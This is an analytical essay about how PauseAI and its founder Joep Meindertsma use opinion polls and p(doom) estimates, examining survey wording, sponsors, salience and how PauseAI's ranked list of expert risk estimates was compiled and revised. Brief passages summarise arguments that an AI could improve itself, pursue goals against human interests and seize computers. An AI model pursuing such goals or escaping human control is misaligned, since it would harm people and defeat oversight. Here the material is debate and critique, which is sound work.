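# Joep Meindertsma's use of opinion polls and p(doom) estimates

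## How Meindertsma argues from polls and risk estimates

Joep Meindertsma is a Dutch software entrepreneur who founded PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. He is a database engineer and co-founded Argu, an open-source platform meant to involve citizens in political decisions, according to the biography in Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg. The biography adds that he was then running a software firm, Ontola, and had read about AI safety for several years before starting PauseAI. PauseAI's *About Us* page says the group was founded in Utrecht in May 2023. By his count, seven people attended its first protest, in Brussels. He now chairs the board of PauseAI Global. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, is a former machine learning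 engineer who led the French chapter before taking the role, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*.

In the February 2025 text of its treaty proposal, PauseAI (2025) asked for a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems, until people know how to build them safely and can keep them under democratic control. Four months earlier, PauseAI (2024) had proposed pausing the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in 2023. A system counted as more powerful if it had over 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training took over 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if its developers could expect it to outdo GPT-4. Every UN member state would sign the treaty, and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs. Narrow systems, such as image recognition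 for diagnosing cancer, would stay legal. Under the 2024 text, the pause would be permanent if nobody ever worked out how to make the more powerful systems safe.

PauseAI's case for this refers to existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. It also refers to p(doom), the probability a person gives that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. Surveys of p(doom) usually report the mean, which is the average of all the answers, and the median, which is the middle answer. PauseAI's *FAQ* puts AI researchers' estimates at a mean of around 14% and a median of 5%. A single very high answer can produce a gap like this. If five hypothetical researchers answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 52%, the median would be 5% and the mean 14%, although four of the five gave a number below the mean.

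### The two pages and who maintains them

One page of PauseAI's website summarizes surveys in a line or two each. They cover what AI researchers think of the danger, how worried the public is about catastrophe, and how much regulation the public would support. Most of the public polls come from the United States and the United Kingdom. The other page, *List of p(doom) values*, ranks estimates by well-known people and a few surveyed groups from highest to lowest and links each to its source. For scale, the list also includes familiar dangers such as Russian roulette and shark attacks. In a short introduction, PauseAI warns that people mean different things by "doom" and often don't state the period their probability covers.

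Public records link Meindertsma to PauseAI's website but do not show that he wrote either page. PauseAI's older instructions place the site's code in a repository under the username "joepio", evidently his, and invite anyone to propose a page, which went live once a maintainer accepted it. The repository is now under the organisation's own name. It held 2,175 recorded changes by 2026, and PauseAI reviews outsiders' edits before publishing them. PauseAI's *Legal Information* page lists PauseAI Global as the site's maintainer and Meindertsma as the contact, while its 2024 list of volunteer teams gives the communications team responsibility for the site. The p(doom) list refers to him in the third person. It is therefore safest to attribute both pages to PauseAI. His interviews and articles are better evidence of how he personally uses the numbers.

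### Expert estimates and the danger

PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* advises volunteers to "defer to experts" and to show people expert polls and surveys, because the scenario is so extreme that a listener's first impulse is to dismiss it as crazy talk. Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that some people call the risk science fiction when he describes it, and others believe him but would rather not think about it. A survey of researchers helps with the first group in particular, because the claim then comes from the people who build the technology rather than from an activist.

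PauseAI states this step most fully when it answers how likely superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, is to cause very bad outcomes. It first gives the estimates of AI safety researchers, which range from 2% to 97% and average 30%, and then the lower estimates of AI researchers in general. It cautions that people may go into safety work because they already fear bad outcomes, and into AI because they already expect good ones. It then asks readers to imagine being invited on a test flight of a new aircraft whose engineers see a 14% chance of a crash, and to consider whether they would board.

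Meindertsma used the same question, with the same 14%, in a July 2025 interview, Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*. It is effective rhetoric, but it leaves out a good deal. The 14% is the mean and the median was only 5%, though few people would board at 5% either. A bigger omission is that many researchers who give these estimates also expect large benefits from AI, whereas the passenger gains little by flying. The comparison also depends on AI researchers being able to judge the risk from AI about as well as engineers can judge an aircraft's.

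Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that the risk would not have to be very high to justify a pause. When Greenberg suggested that dangerous systems might still be far off, Meindertsma agreed that one can pause too early, but said that researchers' estimates of the time until AI reaches superhuman ability had been falling fast. He said society could stop at the median forecast date, at the date given by the earliest tenth of forecasts, or once there is a 1% chance of dangerous AI. He thought the chance of the next training run producing AI at a dangerous level was already above 1%, so society should pause now.

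This 1% is the chance that a dangerous system comes into existence soon. A listener could easily mistake it for a p(doom), which would also depend on what happens after that. He did not cite a survey for the figure. He said that governments can lift a pause, but nobody can undo superhuman intelligence. If that is right, even a low probability is enough to justify a pause, and it hardly matters whether the mean or the median better summarizes researchers' estimates.

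Greenberg pressed him on this point, saying that an AI company might find the proposal frustratingly vague because it sets no clear criterion for ending the pause. Meindertsma agreed that it was vague. He had already said that he was not convinced anyone could build "provably safe" AI, the standard PauseAI was then asking for, and that he did not know exactly how to define the term. The pause could be legally reversed, but he could not say what conditions would end it. Someone who expects great benefits from AI will see a long delay as a serious loss and will want a higher probability of disaster before accepting it.

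### Polls and the remedy

Meindertsma then uses public opinion to argue that a government which acted would have voters behind it. Asked what ordinary people think, he told Clearer Thinking that they were more concerned than he had expected. He recalled a survey from the week before with about three-to-one support for a treaty banning superintelligent AI, and earlier ones with about 70% for slowing down and 60% for a ban. He concluded that the public was "quite in favor of drastic policy measures" and said it was a shame that politicians did not take such measures seriously. In the 2024 proposal, PauseAI made the same argument more briefly, writing that the US public "strongly supports a pause" and linking to polls with 64% and 69% support.

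Greenberg questioned the salience of AI, meaning how much it matters to people when nobody has prompted them. A politician might reply that voters tell pollsters they are concerned about AI but spend their days thinking about health care or their children's schools. "I think you're probably right," Meindertsma answered. He did not think people talked much about AI, especially the risks that concern PauseAI. He maintained the weaker claim that people are concerned to some degree, then returned to the size of the danger.

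After this substantial concession, the polls can still show that no majority would oppose a pause, but not that politicians who ignore the subject will lose support.

PauseAI's strategy documents have moved in the same direction. *Theory of Change* attributes the absence of a pause to the race between companies and between countries, a missing sense of urgency, and a psychology that makes the worst outcomes hard to take in. It rules out a lack of expert concern or public support, since 86% of AI researchers consider the control problem real and important and most people already want AI to slow down. In a 2026 appeal for funding, however, PauseAI wrote that politicians "face no political constituency that cares about existential risk", and described a member of the European Parliament who agreed with the group but could not act without public support. The two accounts are compatible if "support"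 means favourable answers to pollsters in the first and organised pressure in the second, but in that case most of the political work remains to be done despite the favourable polls.

If opinion is favourable but unorganised, the obvious remedy is to organise it, and both the interview with Greenberg and the p(doom) list end with an appeal to join. Below the list's some thirty entries, PauseAI tells readers that, however high their own p(doom) is, they probably agree that AI companies should not gamble with everyone's future. This argument is meant to hold whatever the reader's estimate, which fits the reasoning from a 1% chance, but it will not persuade a reader whose own figure is close to zero.

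Meindertsma also uses the polls to encourage people. He told Clearer Thinking that people go into denial when they hear of a danger they can do nothing about, and that he wants PauseAI to give them some hope. "Many people support a pause; we can actually do this," he said. He suspected that people find bad news easier to believe when they are also given something to do.

### Where he argues without figures

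Meindertsma does not argue mainly from statistics. In 2023 he wrote an article for *Time* with Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about existential risks, and who now sits on PauseAI's board. The article cites no opinion polls or surveys of researchers. The closest it comes to giving figures is to cite two people. The philosopher Toby Ord rates extinction from AI as more likely than extinction from climate change, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war combined. The investor Jaan Tallinn said he had met nobody in AI labs who put the risk from training a next-generation model below 1%.

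Barten and Meindertsma rely mainly on a causal argument in the article. They argue that AI that matches people at most mental work could also do AI research, and so could improve itself repeatedly until it far outstripped human intelligence. Such a system would pursue whatever goal it had. If the goal conflicted with human interests, people could die out as a side effect, much as other species have died out because of farming and economic growth. Developers do not know how to give an AI the right goal reliably, people disagree about what the right goal would be, and competition rewards haste. Barten and Meindertsma mention public support only when they predict that measures that look unrealistic now could gain it quickly once people grasp the situation.

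A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum also challenged the article's account of how AI could defeat humanity. Barten and Meindertsma had compared humanity to someone who plays chess against Magnus Carlsen and can predict losing but not the moves. The commenter replied that the smarter side does not always win if the other starts from a stronger position, since he could beat a top chess program that had to play without its queen. Another reader answered that an AI would have its own advantages in knowledge and speed. Neither argument depends on what percentage of researchers or voters holds a particular view.

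The interviews follow the same pattern. The most detailed scenario he gave Clearer Thinking was about hacking. He estimated that finding an unknown software flaw costs around $100,000. If AI cut that to cents, he argued, attackers could strike immediately, while defenders would need weeks to patch their systems. His stated "primary reason" for a pause was to give safety researchers more time. With Corporate Crime Reporter, after the aircraft question, he argued from the examples of an AI that seizes the world's computers because it was told to calculate pi, and road builders who destroy an anthill without meaning the ants any harm. To show that a global pause is feasible, he pointed to the handful of companies that make advanced chips, not to polls.

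Meindertsma uses the figures mainly at the start of his argument, to persuade a sceptical listener that the subject deserves attention, and again near the end, to suggest that a pause is politically possible. His explanation of why AI would be dangerous comes in between and does not depend on them. He does not seem to think that numbers are enough to change minds. He told Greenberg that he had followed AI safety for about seven years as an interesting abstraction, and began to act only when GPT-3 and GPT-4 made the danger feel like something that could happen to his family.

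### His own estimate

Meindertsma's own entry on the p(doom) list is 40%. PauseAI has added a note beside it: "The remaining 60% consists largely of 'we can pause'."

The note changes what the 40% means, because most of the futures in which he expects things to go well are ones in which people stop building more powerful systems. His estimate of the probability of doom if there is no pause is a separate number. The list does not give it, but it can be roughly calculated by assuming that a pause always prevents catastrophe. If "largely" means 50 of the 60 percentage points, then the futures without a pause make up the other 50 points, and 40 of those end in doom, which is 80%. If "largely" means barely more than half, or about 30 points, the figure is 40 out of 70, about 57%. If it means all 60, doom without a pause is certain. Allowing for pauses that fail would lower these numbers somewhat.

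His 40% is therefore partly a forecast of whether campaigns like his own will succeed. It should fall if governments sign a treaty and rise if he loses hope of one, even if the technology stays the same. This makes it hard to compare with the estimate of someone who assumes that development will continue, since that person could share his view of the technology and still give a much higher number. No other entry on the list notes what would avert the outcome, so readers cannot tell how many of the other estimates account for a possible pause.

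## The page of opinion polls and what it leaves out

PauseAI's polls page, as of 1 January 2026, begins with researchers' views, including the mean and median that Meindertsma draws on, and then turns to the public. Its section on public worry reports that 59% of Americans agree with a statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority, and that 40% of Germans expect AI to influence the world for the worse and 14% for the better. The longest section, on regulation, reports that 87% of Britons would back a law making developers prove their systems safe before release, and that Americans favour a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI by 49% to 20%.

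PauseAI gives no date or sample size for any of the public polls and rarely quotes the question. Readers have to go to the original surveys for these details and to find out who paid for the polls.

### Where the main figures come from

PauseAI credits YouGov, a commercial polling firm, with finding that 72% of Americans want AI to slow down and 8% want it to speed up. YouGov questioned 1,001 American voters online between 18 and 21 July 2023, but its client was the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for cautious AI policy. AIPI published the result in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, the press release announcing its own launch. It described its core mission there as demonstrating that the public "has valid concerns about the future of AI" and wants regulation.

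The pairing of 72% with 8% may also be wrong. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue of polls kept by AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, includes two questions from this poll. After reading brief arguments, 82% wanted to go "slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up. On the other question, 72% wanted to slow AI's development and deployment and 12% wanted to speed them up. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* also gives 82% to 8%. AIPI may have joined the 72% from one question to the 8% from the other, and PauseAI then copied the result. A pairing of 72% with 15%, supposedly from a more detailed version of the question, has also circulated. On any of these figures, people who want AI to slow down outnumber those who want it to speed up by almost five to one or more.

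Whether most respondents favor slowing AI development depends on the answers available. In March 2023 the polling firm Public First offered 2,052 Americans the option of continuing at around the same pace, and 39% chose it. Another 33% wanted to slow down and 11% wanted to accelerate, according to AI Impacts.

PauseAI's figure of 69.1% for a six-month pause on some AI development comes from the Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard AI. For *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) surveyed 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023, using Ipsos, Dynata and other panels. They reused a YouGov question in which respondents read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", but read no opposing view.

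Beside the 69.1%, PauseAI lists 71.3% support for public campaigns to slow AI, 71.0% for regulation that slows it, and 62.9% for a ban on general AI smarter than humans. These three are shares of the people who had an opinion, whereas the 69.1% is a share of all respondents, so the three look somewhat too high by comparison. Some respondents also seem to have agreed with whatever they read, since 71.0% agreed that they supported regulation to slow AI and 37% agreed with a separate statement that they opposed it.

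Respondents were much more evenly divided on the speed of development. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report that 48.9% of the sample thought AI was developing too fast. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have supported a pause without saying that development was too fast.

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) is the source for the 64% who want superhuman AI to wait for proof of safety, or never to exist. The institute, which campaigns on AI and published the 2023 open letter, surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It does not name a polling firm in its summary. It gave participants short definitions and asked about benefits as well as risks. PauseAI reports the result accurately but omits one closer to its own demand, which is that 64% also wanted an "immediate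 pause" on advanced AI until the technology is proven safe.

### What changed after 2024

An October 2024 copy of PauseAI's page *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks* summarises a 2022 survey of AI researchers with the line "Only 18% believe the control problem is not important." The control problem is the difficulty of keeping very capable AI under human control. By January 2026 the line read "82% believe the control problem is important."

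Both sentences describe the same data if everyone who did not call the problem unimportant called it important. The newer one is easier to follow and drops the word "only", which influenced how readers interpreted the number. It also reports a large majority instead of a small minority. Readers still cannot tell whether the 82% consider the problem urgent or merely worth some attention.

The 2024 copy also includes a line from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that regularly polls the public, reporting that 50% of Americans supported a pause and 25% opposed it. That line is missing from the January 2026 copy, which doesn't show why or whether PauseAI has since restored it. The omission isn't enough to conclude that PauseAI was hiding weak results, because the January copy also lacks an alarming survey of AI engineers and startup founders, in which over 60% put their p(doom) above 25%. The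 missing Rethink line still matters because the remaining American figures for a pause are higher, at 69.1% and 66%, and PauseAI gives no figure for opposition beside either of them.

The 66% comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, whose director, Otto Barten, sits on PauseAI's board. PauseAI does not mention the connection beside the figures. It reports that US support for a government-mandated pause rose from 56% to 66%, that US awareness of existential risk rose from 7% to 15%, and that 19% were aware in Britain and the Netherlands.

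How much these rises mean depends on how many people took part. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, a study connected with the observatory, surveyed 300 Americans in April 2023 about a moratorium, before and after showing them media coverage of AI risk. Only 50 people saw each news item. In groups of that size, chance alone can easily produce a ten-point difference. A rise from 56% to 66% would be better evidence of a real change if each poll had several hundred participants.

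### How wording affects support for a pause

The pause question is unusually well tested, because pollsters repeated it in different forms within a few months. YouGov (2023) first asked it of 20,810 US adults on 3 April, shortly after the open letter appeared. After complaints that the poll might have pushed people towards a negative view of AI, YouGov questioned another 1,000 citizens from 7 to 11 April, randomly assigning each to one of three versions. Rethink Priorities then polled 2,444 adults. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) describes this poll as a test of how well YouGov's findings held up under other wordings. AIPI's July poll also included a pause question. AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes* reports that about half of voters supported a legally mandated pause on AI research and a quarter opposed it.

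| Poll (2023) | Respondents | What the question contained | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | 20,810 adults | The letter and its supporters' fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | About 330 citizens | No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | About 330 citizens | The letter and its supporters' fears | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | About 330 citizens | The letter, its supporters' fears and critics' replies | 60% | 20% |
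| Elsey and Moss, April | 2,444 adults | "Some" technology leaders for, others against | 51% | 25% |
| AI Impacts, on AIPI's July poll | 1,001 voters | A "legally enforced" pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

YouGov's test was too small to establish its conclusion that wording seemed to have little effect. With about 330 people in each group, a difference of up to seven points could easily be due to chance, so a moderate effect might have gone unnoticed. The bigger change, from 69% to 61%, happened between two polls that worded the question identically. YouGov noted that it had run the first poll soon after the letter's release. It had also changed the preceding questions, which in the first poll included one on whether AI would overtake human intelligence.

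Elsey and Moss attribute their lower figure to more neutral wording. They removed the number of signatories, wrote that "some" leaders had signed, and added a short opposing view. That is plausible, but YouGov also presented both sides in one version and still found 60% support. The samples also differed. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, an online platform, and used a statistical model to estimate the views of the whole population.

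The Sentience Institute's survey suggests that many supporters are not put off by an opposing argument. In addition to the question that produced the 69.1% figure, the survey included one that mentioned the letter but gave only its critics' argument, that AI research could "create enormous social and economic benefits". Anthis and colleagues report that support was still 65.9%.

The last result in the table is more awkward for PauseAI. In the same poll that found 72% of voters wanted AI to slow down, only 49% supported a legally enforced pause. The page omits the 49%, although it is closer than the 72% to measuring support for what PauseAI wants, a pause that governments enforce by treaty. PauseAI could have included it without harming its case, because supporters still outnumbered opponents by about two to one.

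AI Impacts labels AIPI a "pro-caution advocacy organization" and warns that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda that might affect whether it releases a survey. This is a good reason to look for results that sponsors have not published, but it does not explain the spread in the table. A group that campaigns for caution found the lowest support for a pause, and YouGov found the highest in its own poll.

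None of these questions described PauseAI's full proposal, a pause that would last until developers could show that their systems were safe, and possibly forever. People who would accept a six-month pause might well reject a permanent one. In March 2023, Public First found that 24% of Americans considered banning new AI research a good idea and 48% a bad one. Such a ban would go further than PauseAI's proposal, which leaves narrow systems alone. The closest match is the Future of Life Institute's poll, in which 64% supported a pause until systems were proven safe.

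### Whether people care when nobody asks

The surveys give considerable support to Greenberg's objection that voters who report concern about AI may seldom think about it. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. Some 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reports that fewer than 1% of people considered AI the most important political issue. Even AIPI conceded in a press release that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics". This evidence all dates from 2023, and salience can change quickly.

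Part of the concern reported in polls comes from how the question is asked. In its second April poll, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, which put AI fifth among nine possible causes. But before naming any cause, YouGov had found only 43% concerned about the end of the human race. Anyone concerned about extinction by AI should also be concerned about extinction in general, so YouGov suggested that mentioning a particular cause makes people more likely to report concern.

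Estimates of the danger vary even more between polls. When Public First offered Americans six possible probabilities of extinction from AI within a century, the median answer was 1%. Rethink Priorities asked in June 2023 about extinction by 2100 and got a median of 15%. AI Impacts thinks 15% is far above what people really believe, because the same public ranks several other dangers ahead of AI.

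Elsey and Moss warned that questions on such an unfamiliar subject can produce "pseudo-opinions", answers from people who had no view beforehand. They expected Americans to be receptive to well-designed regulation, but thought there might be "little mass appeal" for more extreme positions, partly because 48% of their respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected the reverse. They did not mention PauseAI, but their warning would cover a position like an indefinite international halt.

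The 48% is no more reliable than the figures it qualifies. Three months earlier, Monmouth University found that only 9% of Americans expected more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm and 46% expected equal amounts of each. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile machines, and offered fewer intermediate answers. By April 2025, Quinnipiac University found 44% expecting more harm than good and 38% the opposite, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anyone who discounts the pause polls because of their wording should also discount the finding that the public is optimistic about AI.

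A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the pause polls with surveys in which almost half of US adults support a ban on factory farming. Most of those adults still buy its products, so the commenter concluded that people can vaguely agree with an idea without backing any specific policy. Another commenter accepted the general point but expected a smaller gap for AI, because a ban on factory farming would take away something most respondents buy, while a pause would take away little that they would notice. People also have a reason to claim they oppose factory farming, since they know others disapprove of it, and there is less of that pressure over AI.

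This second commenter's group had repeated the factory-farming survey and found support closer to 15%. Pollsters have also repeated the pause question many times, and its support has varied by 20 points but has not collapsed in the same way. The Rethink Priorities poll also contains a rough check for exaggeration. Elsey and Moss asked people to guess how many Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. If people had been overstating their fears to please the pollster, their own answers would probably be higher than their guesses about others, although people may misjudge what others think.

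The reply defends the answers as sincere but does not show that they carry political weight. PauseAI has written that politicians face no constituency that cares about existential risk, and the figures on its own page help explain why. If 66% of Americans support a government pause but only 15% are aware of existential risk, most supporters must have other reasons. AI Impacts found that misinformation, automation and loss of privacy were more salient to the public than losing control of AI. Someone who wants a pause to protect jobs may be satisfied by a law on layoffs, and has no obvious reason to write to a legislator about extinction.

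In a comment on PauseAI's funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a volunteer describes their first meeting with a politician's staffer. The staffer claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, which the volunteer found implausible given how badly AI was polling. But a politician's office notices only the people who contact it, and people can give a pollster an unfavourable answer about AI without doing so.

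## How the list of p(doom) values is put together

PauseAI copies the percentages on its polls page from pollsters, who have already calculated them. Most entries on its p(doom) list start as less precise statements, such as interview answers or social media posts, and someone has to decide what number each statement amounts to.

In May 2026, PauseAI's list held 26 estimates, 22 from individuals and four from groups, along with five familiar dangers for comparison. PauseAI says doom most often means AI taking over from humanity, but it can also mean mass deaths from a biological weapon that AI created, social collapse after a cyberattack, or a nuclear war that AI caused. PauseAI admits that definitions vary between people and that missing time horizons make comparison "a bit difficult".

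The table below follows the list's order as of May 2026, with the comparison risks in italics. Nine of the figures come from *The Economics of p(doom)*, in which the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) copied them from PauseAI's list. Most of the others come from people's own statements or from PauseAI's other pages. Where these sources give no number, the neighbouring entries limit what it could be.

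| Entry, highest first | Figure |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.999999%, in his own post |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Over 95% |
| *Russian roulette, ten pulls* | About 84% |
| Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety | Over 80% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster and former OpenAI researcher | 70% |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, writer on AI | Between 50% and 70% |
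| Holden Karnofsky, Emad Mostaque, Jan Leike, Paul Christiano | 50%, or a range with that midpoint |
| AI engineers (survey mean) | Between 40% and 50% |
| Joep Meindertsma | 40% |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster; *gunshot wound to the chest*; Scott Alexander, blogger | Between 30% and 40% |
| AI safety researchers (survey mean) | 30% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 50% in Growiec and Prettner, though his position fits about 30% |
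| Emmett Shear, co-founder of Twitch | 5–50% |
| Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn | Between 20% and 27.5% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| *Russian roulette, one pull* | 16.7% |
| Lina Khan, former head of the US Federal Trade Commission | About 15% |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% |
| Machine learning researchers (survey mean) | 14% |
| Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | Between 7.5% and 14% |
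| Nate Silver, statistician | 5–10% |
| *BASE jumping every week for a year* | Between 0.38% and 7.5% |
| Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts | 0.38% |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | Under 0.01% |
| *Shark attack, yearly risk* | Below LeCun's figure |

The order suggests that PauseAI ranks a range by its midpoint. Amodei's 10–25% has a midpoint of 17.5% and comes just above a single pull of the trigger in Russian roulette (about 16.7%), while Musk's 10–20% comes next to Khan's 15%. A single rank can't show the width of a range like Shear's, which runs from 5%, the median machine learning researcher's estimate, to 50%, Christiano's estimate.

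### What changed between versions

An early version of the list had 19 entries in the opposite order, from LeCun to Yudkowsky. PauseAI must have written it in November 2023 or later, because it describes Shear as a former chief executive of OpenAI, a post he held for a few days that month. PauseAI added Kokotajlo next, then Meindertsma and Yampolskiy by October 2024, and the superforecasters that November, which made 23 entries.

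Some time between then and May 2026, PauseAI reversed the order and added the comparison risks and entries for Mostaque, Hoffman and Silver. PauseAI's guide to the website's code gives no reason for these changes. The list now begins with Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky and the risk of ten pulls of Russian roulette, instead of LeCun and Buterin. Anyone who reads only the first few lines will get a very different impression of expert opinion than before.

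Until October 2024, the page ended with the question "What about yours?" and a link to an app that helped readers estimate the probabilities of various outcomes. By November, PauseAI had replaced this with its appeal for readers to join, whatever their own p(doom).

The revisions also removed qualifications. In the early version, Buterin's figure referred only to AI takeover, Hinton's was the chance of extinction within 30 years if AI went unregulated, and Christiano's cumulative risk rose to 50% once human-level AI existed. By October 2024, PauseAI had removed Buterin's note and changed Hinton's to 20 years with no condition. It removed the other details in November. In the May 2026 version, the only entries with a time horizon are two of the comparison risks, BASE jumping and shark attacks. PauseAI accurately warns about missing time horizons, but it removed some of them itself.

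### Russian roulette as a yardstick

Pulling the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in six chambers has a 1/6 chance, or 16.7%, of killing the player. If the player spins the cylinder before every pull, the chance of surviving ten pulls is (5/6)^10, about 16%, so the chance of dying is about 84%. Without the spins, the player would be certain to die by the sixth pull. PauseAI does not mention spinning, but evidently assumes it, because it ranks ten pulls below Yudkowsky's "over 95%".

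The comparison makes the percentages vivid. A p(doom) of 15% may seem less remote beside the risk from one pull of the trigger, and 50% is slightly less than the risk from four pulls.

It also puts p(doom) estimates in the same column as risks that can be calculated or estimated from records. The odds in Russian roulette follow from the design of the gun, and researchers can estimate the danger of a chest wound or a BASE jump by counting past deaths. They can't do this for superhuman AI because there are no past cases. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), and each figure reflects one person's judgement of how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it is to make safe and how well governments will cope.

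The time periods do not match either. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% a year, which would rank below the yearly risk of weekly BASE jumping. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, another web page that compares AI risk with familiar dangers, first converts estimates to yearly rates. It does not convert a 10% figure from AI researchers because "their survey sets no date". By that standard, most of the estimates on PauseAI's list could not be compared with the risk of a shark attack.

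The comparison to Russian roulette can also understate the danger, because roulette kills one person, who chose to play. Globaia makes a similar point about dam failures, which are local, while an AI catastrophe "would fall on everyone".

### From a remark to a percentage

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, used to have the third-lowest figure on the list, about 10%. In November 2024 PauseAI moved him to the middle, with a note that he had recently said "Kinda 50-50" on good outcomes for humanity and had earlier mentioned 10%. PauseAI had not removed the word "recently" from the note by May 2026.

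Hinton gave both a high and a low figure in a single talk to the AI evaluation group METR in June 2024, though the note reads as though he had changed his mind. His own impression was above 50%, and his estimate after taking everything into account, including other experts' views, was 10–20%. A "50-50" chance of a good outcome also differs from a 50% chance of extinction, since an outcome can be bad in other ways. A midpoint near 30% falls between his two estimates, but he didn't give that figure as either one.

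Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models, moved further on the list. In October 2024 he was listed between Khan and Musk, at around 15%, and a month later at about 50%. The older entry already mentioned the 50% figure, so PauseAI seems only to have changed which of his numbers it used to rank him.

Paul Christiano published several estimates in April 2023. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces his 22% for an AI takeover, which includes 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build themselves. He also gave about 20% for extinction or something close to it, and about 50% for humanity somehow irreversibly ruining its future within ten years of building powerful AI. These outcomes overlap. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* records a figure from 2019, when he thought that failing to align AI made the future 10% worse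 in expectation. This is an average loss of value, not the probability of an event.

The 50% figure is defensible under PauseAI's broad definition of doom. If doom means AI taking over, which PauseAI says is the most common meaning, the right figure is 22%. Both estimates assume that people build powerful AI.

Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, discussed a scenario in August 2022 in which transformative AI arrived very soon. He wrote that he did not have "much sympathy" for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover in that scenario under 10% or over 90%. Wikipedia's table of p(doom) values lists this as an estimate of 10–90%, and his position on PauseAI's list fits the midpoint of that range. But he was saying which views he considered overconfident, and by that standard an estimate of 15% is as acceptable as one of 50%.

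He appears in the list alongside three people whose estimates all seem to put doom at about 50%, although each was answering a different question. Leike gave 10–90% as his own range, Christiano's 50% covers every way of ruining the future, and Mostaque, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, gave 50% for a period he left undefined.

At the bottom of the list, the rewording lowers the estimate instead. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put his p(doom) below 1%. PauseAI lists him at below 0.01%, with the comment that doom is "less likely than an asteroid". Both figures can be true, but PauseAI's upper limit is a hundred times lower. Growiec and Prettner, who cite the list, describe his view as "a confident 0%".

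AI Impacts handles such remarks more carefully, although it calls its page an early draft and last edited it in December 2023. Its table gives the year of each estimate, what the person was estimating and whether it is their latest. AI Impacts warns that the figures are only "glimpses of their thinking at that moment". Several people, including Christiano, had said their estimates were rough or changed from day to day.

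That format also allows more than one estimate per person. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has two rows, 80% for humanity not surviving the next 50 years, and over 90% if there is no major international effort to regulate AI. Another researcher, Adam Gleave, put the chance of AI causing significant harm at 60–70% without any safety work, 30–40% with a typical amount and 10–20% in the best case. Estimates like these would support PauseAI's case for government action better than a single percentage, because they show how much difference people expect action to make.

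### Who is on the list

PauseAI does not explain how it chooses the people on its list. The middle two of the 22 individuals are Lifland and Alexander, so the median estimate is between 30% and 40%, compared with a median of 5% for machine learning researchers. The people listed are known for their views on AI risk, so their median estimate does not show what a typical expert thinks.

Globaia also refers its readers to Wikipedia's table, which shows how much the choice of people matters. By late 2026 it listed 39 people, with a median of around 20% when ranges are counted at their midpoints. Of the 21 who were not on PauseAI's list in May, nine gave 10% or less, including the investor Marc Andreessen and the software engineer Grady Booch, both at about zero. Five gave 75% or more, among them the physicist Max Tegmark. PauseAI's list therefore leaves out people at both ends, but more at the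 low end. This need not be deliberate, since people who think the risk is negligible have less reason to estimate it.

Wikipedia also dates most of its entries, whereas PauseAI gives no dates for individuals. Bengio's 20%, for example, is dated July 2023, and Buterin's 12% is dated August 2025. But the dates are not always right. The table dates an estimate of 5–50% by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to May 2025, which is when an editor retrieved the source, an interview from May 2011.

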